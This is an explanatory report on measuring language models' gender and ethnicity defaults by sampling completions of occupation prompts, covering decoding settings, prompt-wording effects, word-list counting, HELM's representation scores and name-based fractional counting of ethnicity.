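# Estimating a Language Model's Demographic Priors by Sampling Completions of Occupation Prompts

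## What the method measures and where it came from

Sampling completions of occupation prompts is a way to estimate a language model's demographic prior, which is how often its text gives a person each gender, ethnicity or other demographic trait when the prompt does not specify it. A researcher writes a prompt that names an occupation and nothing else about the person, such as "The nurse said that". The model continues the prompt many times, and the researcher counts the continuations that contain words like "she", "man" or "Hispanic". The resulting shares estimate the prior. The method requires only the ability to send the model text and read its output. Researchers at OpenAI and at two universities in Los Angeles ran the earliest similar tests in 2019 on GPT-2, one of the first models to write coherent paragraphs.

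### From prompt to completion

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) puts the usual vocabulary at 30,000 to 250,000 tokens; a rare word like "preposterous" might take up three. Given a text, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function then turns these scores into next-token probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the text "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

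To generate text, the program draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it, then computes new probabilities for the next position and draws again. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The completion is the text generated after the prompt.

The same prompt gives different completions because of the random draw. In the textbook's example, a third of the runs would continue with "the", and the text after it would differ from the text after "all". A single completion in which the nurse is a woman is therefore weak evidence, since a model that strongly favours "she" and a model that slightly favours it will both produce one most of the time. The two models can only be distinguished by the share of such completions over many draws. Statisticians call this share a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that it estimates an event's probability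 by how often the event occurs in random draws.

Most programs do not draw from the raw probabilities. They apply decoding settings, of which three are common:

- Temperature divides every score by a chosen number before the softmax, so that values below 1 favour the likeliest tokens and values above 1 flatten the distribution.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold *p*.

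Both cut-offs set the probability of every excluded token to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) sets out. They are meant to improve the quality of the text. Thousands of implausible tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to make a paragraph incoherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, argued that a fixed *k* works poorly because the number of plausible next tokens ranges from one to about a thousand.

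These settings affect any measurement of a demographic prior. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Similarly, if a model gives "she" three times the probability of "he", a temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio to nine to one, and a strict cut-off may remove "he" altogether. Researchers can't always choose the settings. The 7 October entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) lists temperature, top-p and top-k among the parameters that can make a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 fail. Where that happens, researchers have to measure the model under whatever settings the company applies.

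The response to a prompt also depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text. A chat model is a base model after post-training, in which developers train it further on example answers, human preferences or rewards until it follows instructions. Given "The nurse said that", a base model continues the sentence, while a chat model may treat the fragment as a message and ask what the nurse said. Researchers can avoid this by explicitly telling the model to complete the sentence, or by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply for it. Anthropic also lists prefilling among the things that can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5.

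### A small invented run

Suppose a researcher draws 200 completions of "The nurse said that". Of these, 150 contain a female word, 10 contain a male word, and 40 contain neither, as in "The nurse said that visiting hours were over." These numbers and those for a librarian in the row below are invented.

| Prompt | Female | Male | Neither | Female share of all completions | Female share where gender appears |
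|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said that" | 150 | 10 | 40 | 75% | 94% |
| "The librarian said that" | 75 | 5 | 120 | 37.5% | 94% |

The nurse is female in 75% of all completions (150 of 200), which is the chance that a reader of one completion encounters a female nurse. Among only the completions that mention gender, the share is 94% (150 of 160). The two figures are related by coverage, the share of completions in which a group can be recognised, which here is 80% (160 of 200). Coverage multiplied by the share among gendered completions gives the share of all completions (0.80 × 0.9375 = 0.75).

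A study should say which share it reports, because the nurse and the librarian have the same female share among gendered completions, while the nurse's female share of all completions is twice the librarian's. The share among gendered completions seems the natural choice for comparison with official statistics, which put every worker in some group, but it leaves out the unmarked completions. If the 40 unmarked nurse texts had continued until each mentioned a gender, the female share could have ended anywhere between 75% (all 40 male) and 95% (all 40 female). The same reasoning gives a range from 37.5% to 97.5% for the librarian, which is too wide to be a useful estimate. A share of 94% is therefore a much weaker finding when coverage is low.

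### A default in the output

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and rescales the result to give the posterior. Language model researchers use the word more loosely. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several open models 50 variants of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads. The researchers call this default the model's prior, but say they do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

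Their follow-up tests support that caution. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of around 60% to 80%, mostly regardless of the stated rate. When the prompt instead listed earlier flips, the models moved towards the right distribution, roughly in line with Bayes' rule. An ideal reasoner would use both kinds of evidence. A default measured without evidence therefore does not show how the model will respond to evidence, and there is no obvious reason why this problem should be easier for gender than for coins.

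Something closer to a literal Bayesian prior may exist inside language models, but it concerns words. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that models store the overall frequency of each token in their training text along a single direction of the internal space from which they compute their scores. The prediction then splits into two factors:

P(token | context) ∝ (frequency of token)^λ × (contribution of the context)

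The exponent λ controls how much the model relies on raw frequency. This prior reflects how common "she" is in English text generally, regardless of occupation. In this report, "demographic prior" means the distribution conditioned on a prompt such as "The nurse said that", written P(group | occupation, prompt wording, decoding settings). It is a "prior" only in that the prompt contains no direct information about the person's group.

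A prior estimated from completions is not a belief, because what a model writes can differ from what it answers when asked directly. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually performs 22 jobs and household tasks, and put the same questions to eight models. For the five general-purpose models, the answers correlated with the survey at 0.81 on average. The researchers then asked for scripts, podcasts and other media about a person doing the job or task, without mentioning gender, and recorded the protagonist's gender. On a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), the output moved 0.72 points towards male.

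Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because a protagonist can only be male, female or unspecified, while an answer can take five values. About three quarters of the gap remained when the researchers put both on a three-point scale. The gap also depends on language. For the three countries outside the United States, it was much smaller and not statistically significant when the prompts were in English. Still, if the answers to direct questions expressed a belief about who does the work, the stories did not match it. Kazemi and colleagues decline to infer any cognitive mechanism and treat the gap as a difference between two prompt formats. The same caution applies to the sampled prior, which describes what a model writes in one format.

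### Two directions of prompting

An occupation prompt gives the model a job, and the researcher counts the genders or ethnicities in its responses. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), a recent example, had four models write personas for 41 occupations and compared the personas' gender and race with US labour statistics. Many studies do the reverse, naming or hinting at a group and counting the jobs. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, prompts conveyed gender only through a person's name, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) gave "engineer" as the occupation of 95.2% of the males.

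That figure describes the model's answers about men and doesn't show what share of its engineers are men. "Engineer" was also the model's most frequent answer for almost every other demographic group. Suppose it came up for 60% of the women, which is another invented number. Among equal numbers of men and women, men would then make up 95 of every 155 engineers, or 61%. A group can be strongly skewed toward an occupation while the occupation is only mildly skewed toward that group, because the second skew also depends on how often the occupation comes up for everyone else.

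In a human population, Bayes' rule relates the probability of an occupation given a group to the probability of a group given an occupation. A language model computes the probabilities of what follows "The woman worked as" separately from those of what follows "The engineer said that", and nothing in its training forces the two sets to agree. A study that prompts from group to occupation therefore cannot replace a measurement of an occupation's demographic prior, even if both are described as studies of occupational bias. The word "prior" does not distinguish them, since Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), who prompted GPT-2 from group to occupation in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, also use it.

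### Origins in 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019, from a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) up to one with 1.5 billion, and used the time to study possible harms. In the accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) introduce the term "bias probe" for an input meant to bring out a model's tendency to produce certain kinds of output. They expected that mapping a large model would take many probes.

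In an appendix, the researchers collected at least 100 outputs for each prompt, reviewed them and sorted them into categories, which for gender were male, female and genderless. This is the same counting procedure described above, including the leftover category, but the prompts named roles in crime reports and religion rather than jobs. After "The criminal", GPT-2 mostly wrote about men, which the reviewers could tell from words like "he", "his", "man" and "male". After "The victim", the outputs leaned only slightly male, but the kinds of violence differed, with more shootings for men and more sexual and domestic violence for women. In police descriptions, GPT-2 most often described suspects as "white" or "black".

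Solaiman and colleagues compared some of these results with official figures, such as men's 73% share of US arrests in 2017. They noted that replacing "suspect" with another word might change the results. They described the tests as preliminary and wrote that no standard way of measuring bias existed. Because the appendix used a handful of prompts and about 100 outputs for each, it is best read as a demonstration. The 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter versions did not differ significantly on gender, race or religion.

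The other early study was more systematic and measured something else. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) wrote ten prompt templates, each with a slot for one of six groups: woman, man, Black person, White person, gay person or straight person. Five templates covered the context of occupation ("XYZ worked as", "XYZ earned money by") and five covered respect ("XYZ was known for", "XYZ was described as"). They drew 500 samples for each combination of group and context from the small version of GPT-2 and from an older Google model. According to Kirk and colleagues, this means 100 samples per template.

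They scored each sentence for "regard", their term for how favourably a text makes a group appear, rather than counting jobs. Regard differs from sentiment, which is the general tone of the wording. A sentence about a pimp whose friend was happy has a cheerful tone but still makes the person look bad. Three annotators labelled 360 sentences in which "XYZ" replaced the group, so that their own views of the group would not affect the labels. The sentiment and regard labels correlated strongly in respect contexts (0.95) and less so in occupation contexts (0.70), where the wording tends to be neutral and regard depends on the job itself.

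A classifier trained on these labels then scored the full set of samples. In occupation contexts, GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black people, women and gay people, and "prostitute" was a frequent job. In respect contexts, it wrote more negatively about men than about women, so a result from one kind of template may not carry over to another. The scores are rough, since the classifier was right about 79% of the time in occupation contexts, on a test set of only 30 sentences.

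Regard also misses how a model divides jobs between groups, which an occupation prompt is meant to find. A model that made every man a surgeon and every woman a judge would presumably score similarly well for both, even though it divided the jobs completely by gender. Counting the jobs given to each group measures that division, regardless of how flattering the jobs are. OpenAI's 2020 occupation test on GPT-3 put the job in the prompt, as "The nurse said that" does, and looked at the gender of the words that followed.

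## Occupation prompts and the effect of their wording

The table gives one example of each common way to put a job into a prompt, with a nurse as the worker.

| Prompt form | Example | Where gender appears |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence stem | "The nurse said that" | In a pronoun or noun, if the model writes one |
| Question about gender | "Picture a nurse. What is the nurse's gender? Answer with one word." | In the answer |
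| Story request | "Write the opening of a story about a nurse." | In the character's name, pronouns or description |
| Persona form | "Fill in a profile of a nurse: name, age, gender, ethnicity." | In the gender field |

### What each form makes the model do

A model can complete a sentence stem without indicating gender, but researchers can raise coverage by ending the stem where a pronoun is likely to come next. Chen, C R and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, which they later revised to cover models from 2024. Their OccuGender benchmark includes stems such as "I recently met a [JOB]." The next sentence will often begin with "He", "She" or "They".

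A story request produces a longer text with more chances for gender to appear. In *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked six smaller models for the opening of a story about a worker in each of 100 occupations, 75 times per occupation. They required the main character's full name and inferred gender from it. They preferred stories to questions partly because a story request does not reveal that the test is about gender. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 58 occupations, and men did in 5. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) uses prompts that briefly describe a person, for instance by profession or academic field, and request a suitable name instead of a story. Each prompt was run 100 times.

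A story may not reveal the worker's gender if the worker narrates it. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models in German, reports that Llama models in particular tended to write in the first person. The researchers added "in the third person" to their prompts to prevent this.

The gender field in a persona form ensures that nearly every output includes a gender, but it also puts the word "gender" in the prompt. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) left the field out in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They gave versions of OLMo 3, an open model family, a profile containing only an occupation and a level of education, and had them write a narrative about the person. They instructed the chat versions to write up to 300 words, but gave the base model a first-person description that ended with the opening of a narrative.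 Any difference between the base model and the chat versions could therefore come from the wording as well as the training.

### Asking about gender directly

A direct question can measure something other than the prior. Suppose a model makes the nurse a woman in 87% of its stories, each of which is one draw from a distribution. If a researcher instead asks for the gender of the typical nurse, the sampled share of women could be 100%, because the right answer is always the most common group. A prompt like "Picture a nurse" falls between the two because it invites a single example, so a model could reasonably answer "male" now and then. OccuGender averages over 25 direct questions that include both kinds.

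Kazemi and colleagues found that the male share averaged 44% in answers to direct questions and 66% in generated media. For cooks, it rose from 16% to 79%. The figures for the answers depend on a conversion that counts "most often men" as 75% male, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

However, the direction of the effect varies between models. For jobs that men dominate in the United States, seven of the ten models tested in OccuGender gave a higher male share with direct questions than with sentence stems, and three gave a lower share. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 96.2% with questions and 80.8% with stems, while Llama-2-7B gave 73.5% with questions and 89.6% with stems, so no fixed correction would convert one kind of measurement into the other.

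### Mentioning gender or giving an instruction

A prompt can bring up gender without asking a question about it. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested the effects of mentioning gender and of phrasing the prompt as a task, in all four combinations. The plainest prompt was "There is a person with [physical attribute]." Adding "Complete the following description" made it an instruction, and adding "while inferring the described person's gender" drew attention to gender. The attributes were physical traits such as a moustache or long hair, so the results apply to occupations only by analogy.

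The researchers ran four types of task, including multiple choice, on six open chat models. Some combinations were impossible, since a multiple-choice prompt needs an instruction, which left 11 conditions. For each pair of prompts, they compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they":

D = ½ × ( |P₁(he) − P₂(he)| + |P₁(she) − P₂(she)| + |P₁(they) − P₂(they)| )

This is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose one prompt gives 60% "he", 20% "she" and 20% "they", and another gives 30%, 20% and 50%. The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, meaning that 30% of the probability has moved from "he" to "they".

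For most models, the average distance was about 0.5. Mentioning gender typically moved the distribution by around 0.6. Adding an instruction had a smaller effect on average, though in some models it ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the attribute. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, adding an instruction had a larger effect than mentioning gender. Gao and Kreiss interpret a score of 0.5 as a change of pronoun in about half the cases, but the same score would result if half the probability moved in every case.

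Prompts that looked more like a bias test consistently produced fewer uses of "he" and more of "they", while the change in "she" varied between models. Only 1.5% of the completions that began with "they" went on to state a gender, so the increase in "they" did not just move gendered wording to later in the completion.

Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may have learned different patterns for text that resembles a bias test, and they stress that this does not require awareness of being tested. Part of the shift also has simpler explanations. Telling a model to infer someone's gender changes the task as well as the topic. In the multiple-choice prompts in the paper's appendix, the version that mentions gender offers the option "They" where the other offers "She". The experiment shows that such edits have large effects but can't fully separate the reasons for them.

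Adding a few words to a prompt can reverse the measured bias. Gao and Kreiss took an existing test in which a model chooses between women and men and added "Gender Bias Test:" to the start of each prompt. On one set of items, the score of Flan-T5-large, an older open model, went from 0.42 to −0.10. The scores of the other three Flan-T5 sizes kept the same sign but were much smaller. For example, the largest model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.19.

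Removing all signs of a test from a prompt can leave fewer usable outputs. When Gao and Kreiss counted sampled choices, they excluded any condition in which more than 60% of the outputs contained no pronoun. This rule removed the plainest completion prompt for two of the six models, with 64% and 82% of outputs unusable.

Instructions about fairness can have even larger effects, and those effects can differ widely between similar instructions. Without such an instruction, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a male share of 73.3% on a small set of OccuGender's stems for male-dominated jobs. Adding "Please do not think based on gender stereotypes" lowered it to 50.7%, and an instruction to assume that all genders are equally represented in all occupations lowered it to 6.8%. When Kazemi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 not to default to a male protagonist, the correlation between its output and the local survey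 fell from 0.45 to −0.09. A system prompt, the standing instruction a company or user gives a model before a conversation, could change a measured prior in the same way.

### Templates that do not mention gender

Neutral-looking templates also produce different ratios of "he" to "she". In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) filled 17 templates with a long list of professions and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word in four sizes of GPT-2. Averaged over professions, "he" was 1.5 times as likely as "she" after "The [job] cried because", 2.6 times as likely after "The [job] said that", and 4.0 times as likely after "The [job] drove because".

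The researchers then replaced the profession with "person". If the job had caused the preference for "he", most of it should have disappeared, but between 56% and 77% of the gap between the two probabilities remained, depending on the size of the model. In the small version of GPT-2, the gap fell from 0.164 to 0.126. Much of what the templates measured was therefore GPT-2's general preference for "he" in that kind of sentence.

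Alnegheimish and colleagues proposed using sentences from Wikipedia instead, edited so that a pronoun could follow. One reads "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where". With these prompts, the gap for the small GPT-2 was only 0.060.

That comparison has a weakness, because the gap between two probabilities also depends on how likely the model is to write any pronoun. The templates "wanted that" and "slept because" favour "he" by almost the same ratio, 1.98 and 1.90, but their gaps are 0.006 and 0.132 because a pronoun is far more likely after "because". The gap may be smaller with Wikipedia sentences partly because GPT-2 was less likely to write a pronoun there. A dictionary-style definition with "where" added at the end is also not very natural. The researchers warn against treating one kind of prompt as more accurate than the other.

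### Paraphrases and repeated runs

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded existing bias tests for four tasks while trying to keep their meaning. One test compared how positively a model rated the emotions in sentences about men and sentences about women. Of 40 reworded templates, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. Only one switched from favouring men to favouring women, and in most of the others a significant difference was no longer significant.

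The results of a fill-in-the-blank test varied more with wording. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the model associated 22% of positive traits more with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered the figure to 6%.

Rewording can also change which model looks more biased. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) edited a test in which a model decides whether a pronoun refers to a worker or to another person. A model based on SpanBERT appeared less biased than a small question-answering model on the original sentences, but more biased when the researchers put an adjective before the occupation. It is natural to vary adjectives in occupation prompts too, and OpenAI's GPT-3 test included versions with "competent" and "incompetent".

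These two studies used small models that labelled text or filled in blanks, so they provide little evidence of the size of the effect in current chat models. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*. They presented the same multiple-choice questions in 22 formats, for example with letters or bullets before the options, and ran each format five times. The median share of variance in scores that format accounted for ranged from 55% to 90% across four bias measures.

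With 22 formats and five runs each, chance alone would attribute about 19% of the variance to the format. Each score also averages over many questions, so repeated runs differ little and even a modest effect of format can account for most of the variance. One of the paper's most striking examples, a 57-fold difference between two GLM 4.7 Flash scores, is the difference between a small bias and practically none (0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1). Still, the models' rankings changed a great deal between formats, which matters to anyone using such a test to choose a model.

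Sending the same prompt several times helps separate the effect of wording from randomness. *BiAxisBias* (2026) reports this check for models that chose between two options for each of a set of statements. The choice changed at least once in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings, compared with 6.3% when researchers sent the same wording three times. Wording had a real effect, but it would have looked more than twice as large without the repeated runs.

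Text around the prompt can also affect the completion. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five open models choose a pronoun for sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." In some runs, they first added a sentence about the customer's car that referred to the customer as male or female. The added sentence gave no information about the mechanic, but it often shifted the pronoun the models chose for the mechanic, usually towards the customer's gender.

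Without the extra sentence, the choices of four of the five models correlated with human gender stereotypes. With it, the correlation remained significant only for Llama 3.1 8B, and only when the pronoun in that sentence was masculine. Unrelated sentences without pronouns had less effect. The models could choose only between masculine and feminine pronouns, so the experiment does not show how often they would have avoided gender.

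### Separating the job from the template

If a template's wording affects which pronoun the model produces, a researcher who uses different templates for different jobs may mistake that effect for a difference between the jobs. Suppose a model continues template A with "he" 80% of the time and template B with "he" 40% of the time, whatever the job. If the researcher uses only A for engineers and only B for nurses, engineers will appear twice as likely as nurses to be male. If the researcher uses both templates equally often for each job, the rate will be 60% for both jobs.

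C. R. Chen and colleagues describe this as confounding, where a common cause affects both the supposed cause and the result. In their example, a sentence from StereoSet, an older benchmark, starts with "She was confident in" and leaves a blank. A model that fills in "herself" may be following the word "She" rather than associating confidence with women. The common cause is the test writer, whose intention to write about a woman shaped both the template and the traits in it.

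In the notation of causal inference, do(job) means that the researcher sets the job without changing how templates are chosen. The ordinary conditional probability and the causal one differ only in how they weight the templates:

P(gender | job) = Σ P(gender | job, template) × P(template | job)

P(gender | do(job)) = Σ P(gender | job, template) × P(template)

Both sums run over all templates, and they are equal if the choice of template does not depend on the job. OccuGender ensures this by pairing each of 40 jobs, half dominated by women and half by men, with each of 50 templates. It then averages the probabilities that a model assigns to male, female and neutral words.

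With sentence stems, the average male share for male-dominated jobs ranged from 73% to 94% across the ten models, and the female share for female-dominated jobs ranged from 55% to 87%. Every job was tested with the same templates, so the choice of templates can't explain the difference between the two groups.

A template that favours "he" will raise the male share of every job, even if the researcher uses the same template for all of them. While developing their benchmark, Chen and colleagues noticed that models often associated the active voice, as in "gave me suggestions", with men, and that this could override or amplify the effect of the job. They used many different templates so that individual effects would average out.

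### Whether wording effects average out

*Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) cites 2024 work by Mizrahi and colleagues that found an average over paraphrased instructions to be more stable than a score from a single prompt. The average still depends on which prompts are included.

Among the 17 GPT-2 templates from 2022, the six that end in "that" have an average gap of 0.064 between the probabilities of "he" and "she", while the eleven that end in "because" have an average gap of 0.167. Adding templates of either type would make that type's average more precise but would not bring the two averages together. The overall average of 0.131 therefore depends on how many templates happen to have each ending. The ratio of "he" to "she" depends less on the ending, with averages of 2.3 and 2.5, but using it does not remove the difference between templates that contain "cried" and those that contain "drove".

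Wording effects average out only if the templates represent a defined population of prompts. OccuGender's population is hard to define because ChatGPT-4o wrote the templates from one example of a direct question and one of a stem. At least eight of the 25 stems are about someone who helped, advised or inspired the speaker, or whom the speaker admires, while one is about an argument. If models use "he" more or less often in complaints than in praise, a different mix of stems would give a different average.

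A study can define its population of prompts narrowly. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) describes prompts with a header, instructions and a footer, each in three wordings, around a fixed test item. With two possible orders, this gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 versions. An average over all 54 has a clear meaning, but it applies only to that family of prompts and not to story requests.

Another option is to sample the requests that people actually send. This brings back the dependence that OccuGender was designed to remove, since people presumably ask different things about nurses than about engineers. That is a problem for isolating the effect of the job, which requires the same templates for every job. Estimating how often users encounter a female nurse instead requires the templates that people use for each job, weighted as in the first of the two formulas above, and this can give a different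 average.

Averaging can also hide effects that vary from case to case. Kumar and colleagues found that in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the added pronoun did more than cause a general shift towards one gender. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) examines quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. In one small model, quantization reduced biased answers under all five wordings of the test, but the reduction ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. For many other models and settings, whether biased answers increased or decreased depended on the wording.

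### What to report about the prompts

Gao and Kreiss recommend using varied prompts and reporting the range of results across them. For a demographic prior estimated from occupation prompts, a reader needs at least the following information:

- The exact text of every prompt, with any system prompt, prefilled words and answer options in their order. If base and chat models received different wording, the report should give both versions.
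- Who or what wrote the templates, which population of prompts they represent and how much weight each one has in the average.
- Whether every occupation went into every template.
- The result and the coverage for each template, along with the result when "person" replaces the occupation. A strong preference for one gender after "The person said that" is not evidence about nurses.
- How much the result varies when the researcher repeats the same prompt, as a baseline for judging differences between wordings.

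## Recognising and counting demographic words

To turn completions into an estimate, a person or a program must decide which group each text describes. This usually takes four steps: choosing the words that indicate a group, finding them in the text, working out who they refer to, and dealing with texts that contain no such words or contain words for several groups.

### From text to label

Most studies begin with a word list. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a large benchmark from Stanford University, has 20 words for each of two genders. They include pronouns and nouns such as "woman" and "boys". But half the words on each list are family terms such as "aunt" and "nephews", which in a story about a nurse probably refer to someone other than the nurse.

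A program then searches the text for these words. It has to match whole words, since "the" contains "he" and "woman" contains "man". It usually ignores capitalisation so that "She" and "she" count alike, but then it can't distinguish the title in "Miss Lopez" from the verb in "did not miss a shift".

A demographic word in a completion may describe someone other than the worker named in the prompt. This invented completion contains one female word and four male words, although the nurse is a woman: "The nurse said that she had spoken to the patient's father. He was driving in with his brother." Linking each word to the person it refers to, called coreference resolution, is the hardest of the four steps to automate.

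Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, used a language model to identify demographic words. In 2023 they had collected 500,000 short stories from five models, with prompts such as one asking for a story about an American doctor working an overtime shift. They used GPT-3.5 to list the character's name and every word that referred to the character in each story. A program discarded any listed word that did not occur in the story, and they used a word list to assign a gender from the rest.

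To check how accurately GPT-3.5 extracted gender references, the researchers labelled 4,600 stories by hand. At first, 92.3% of the references it extracted were correct (its precision), but it found only 80.4% of those present (its recall). After further training on 150 other hand-labelled stories, chosen to cover the kinds of case it had got wrong, precision rose to 98.0% and recall to 97.0%.

Some texts still have no usable cue, or have conflicting ones. Shieh and colleagues labelled a character "Unspecified" if nothing matched and "Unsure" if words from several gender categories did. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, describe a simpler rule that needs no coreference resolution. A three-sentence passage that mentions the job counts for a group only if it contains a word from that group's list and none from any other group's. In a pilot on English Wikipedia,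 excluding mixed passages made the labels more precise and lost few correct ones. It may lose more in stories about work, which tend to include many patients, customers and colleagues.

### Every mention or one vote

The three ways of counting disagree about the nurse and the patient's father.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count every mention | 1 female, 4 male |
| One vote if only one group's words appear | No label |
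| One vote for the group of the nurse | Female |

Counting mentions also gives more weight to long or pronoun-heavy texts. Suppose nine completions each describe a female nurse with a single "she", while a tenth describes a male nurse with eleven male words. Women make up 90% of the nurses but only 45% of the gendered words (9 of 20). A demographic prior is a share of workers, not of gendered words, so each completion should count once.

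HELM counts mentions. Its demographic representation score takes *k* groups, each with a word list *A*, and adds up how often the words on each list occur across all the generated texts *y*:

C(i) = Σ (over words w in Aᵢ) Σ (over texts y) count of w in y

P(i) = C(i) / [C(1) + … + C(k)]

demographic representation = ½ × Σᵢ | P(i) − 1/k |

The last line is the total variation distance between the observed shares and equal shares. For k groups, it can't exceed (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three ethnic groups.

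The stereotypical association score repeats the calculation for one term at a time, such as "nurse", using only the texts that contain the term. It then averages the results over a list of terms. The following example uses invented counts, and no text in it mentions both jobs.

| Texts that mention | Female words | Male words | Female share | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 30 | 10 | 75% | 0.25 |
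| "engineer" | 12 | 28 | 30% | 0.20 |
| Either job | 42 | 38 | 52.5% | 0.025 |

For the nurse, the distance is ½ × (|0.75 − 0.5| + |0.25 − 0.5|) = 0.25. The stereotypical association score is the average of the two jobs' distances, (0.25 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.225, while demographic representation over all the texts is only 0.025. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) treats a low demographic representation score as a sign of fair representation. Here the score is low only because the two jobs' skews almost cancel out.

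Neither score shows the direction of the skew. If 75% of the gendered words in the nurse texts were male, the distance would still be 0.25. An estimate of a demographic prior should therefore include the shares P(i), with the distance as a summary.

The scores are easy to run today. *LangFair* (2025) presents an open-source Python library from the US company CVS Health. According to the company's documentation, the library's *StereotypicalAssociations* function is adapted from HELM's code. Users can supply their own word lists. The function examines adjectives by default, so researchers studying jobs have to select professions or provide a list of them. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents another Python library, which includes both scores.

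LangFair's function takes only a list of responses, so it can miss completions of occupation prompts. If a model completes "The nurse said that" with "she was tired", the completion doesn't contain the word "nurse", and the function would leave it out of the nurse's score unless the researcher first joined the prompt to it. HELM's list of professions also includes "waitress", "businesswoman", "nun" and "dad". These words already specify a gender, so an association between "waitress" and female words is little evidence of which gender a model defaults to when none is stated.

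### Why ethnicity is harder

It is hard to write more than a few sentences about a person in English without using a pronoun, and the common singular pronouns mark gender. English grammar doesn't mark ethnicity. A writer can state it outright or hint at it through a name, a language or a place of birth, but there is usually no reason to state it. Shieh and colleagues searched their 500,000 stories for explicit terms and found "Native American" in 109 and "Inuit" in 13.

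Names are therefore the main source of evidence. HELM lists 20 surnames for Asian people, 20 for White people and 16 for Hispanic people, but has no list for Black people. Jackson and Williams, which are common surnames among Black Americans, are on the White list, so a Black character called Jackson would add to the White count. The lists would also miss most characters in short stories, because 90.9% of the responses that Shieh and colleagues collected used only first names.

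Shieh and colleagues therefore worked from first names and avoided assigning each name to a single group. Their method, fractional counting, divides a character among groups according to how real people with that name describe themselves:

share of race r for a name = (people with the name who report race r) / (all people with the name)

The estimate for a set of stories is the average of these shares over all the named characters. In the data, 88.0% of people named John and 74.9% of people named Sarah are White, so a set with one John and one Sarah has an estimated White share of 81%. Assigning each name to its largest group would give 100%.

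The shares come mainly from Florida voter registrations, which cover 27.4 million people and about 447,000 first names. These records have no separate category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, or for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. For those two groups, the researchers used names of living people on Wikipedia and treated country of origin as a stand-in for race. In stories without a power difference between characters, the estimated White share ranged from 71.0% to 84.1% across the models and the three types of scenario (school, work and relationships). The US Census figure the researchers used was 58.9%.

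The data contained the names of 612,085 of the 612,181 named characters (99.98%). This is a weaker form of coverage than for gender, because the word "she" in a story establishes the nurse's gender, whereas a match for "Sarah" only provides a set of probabilities.

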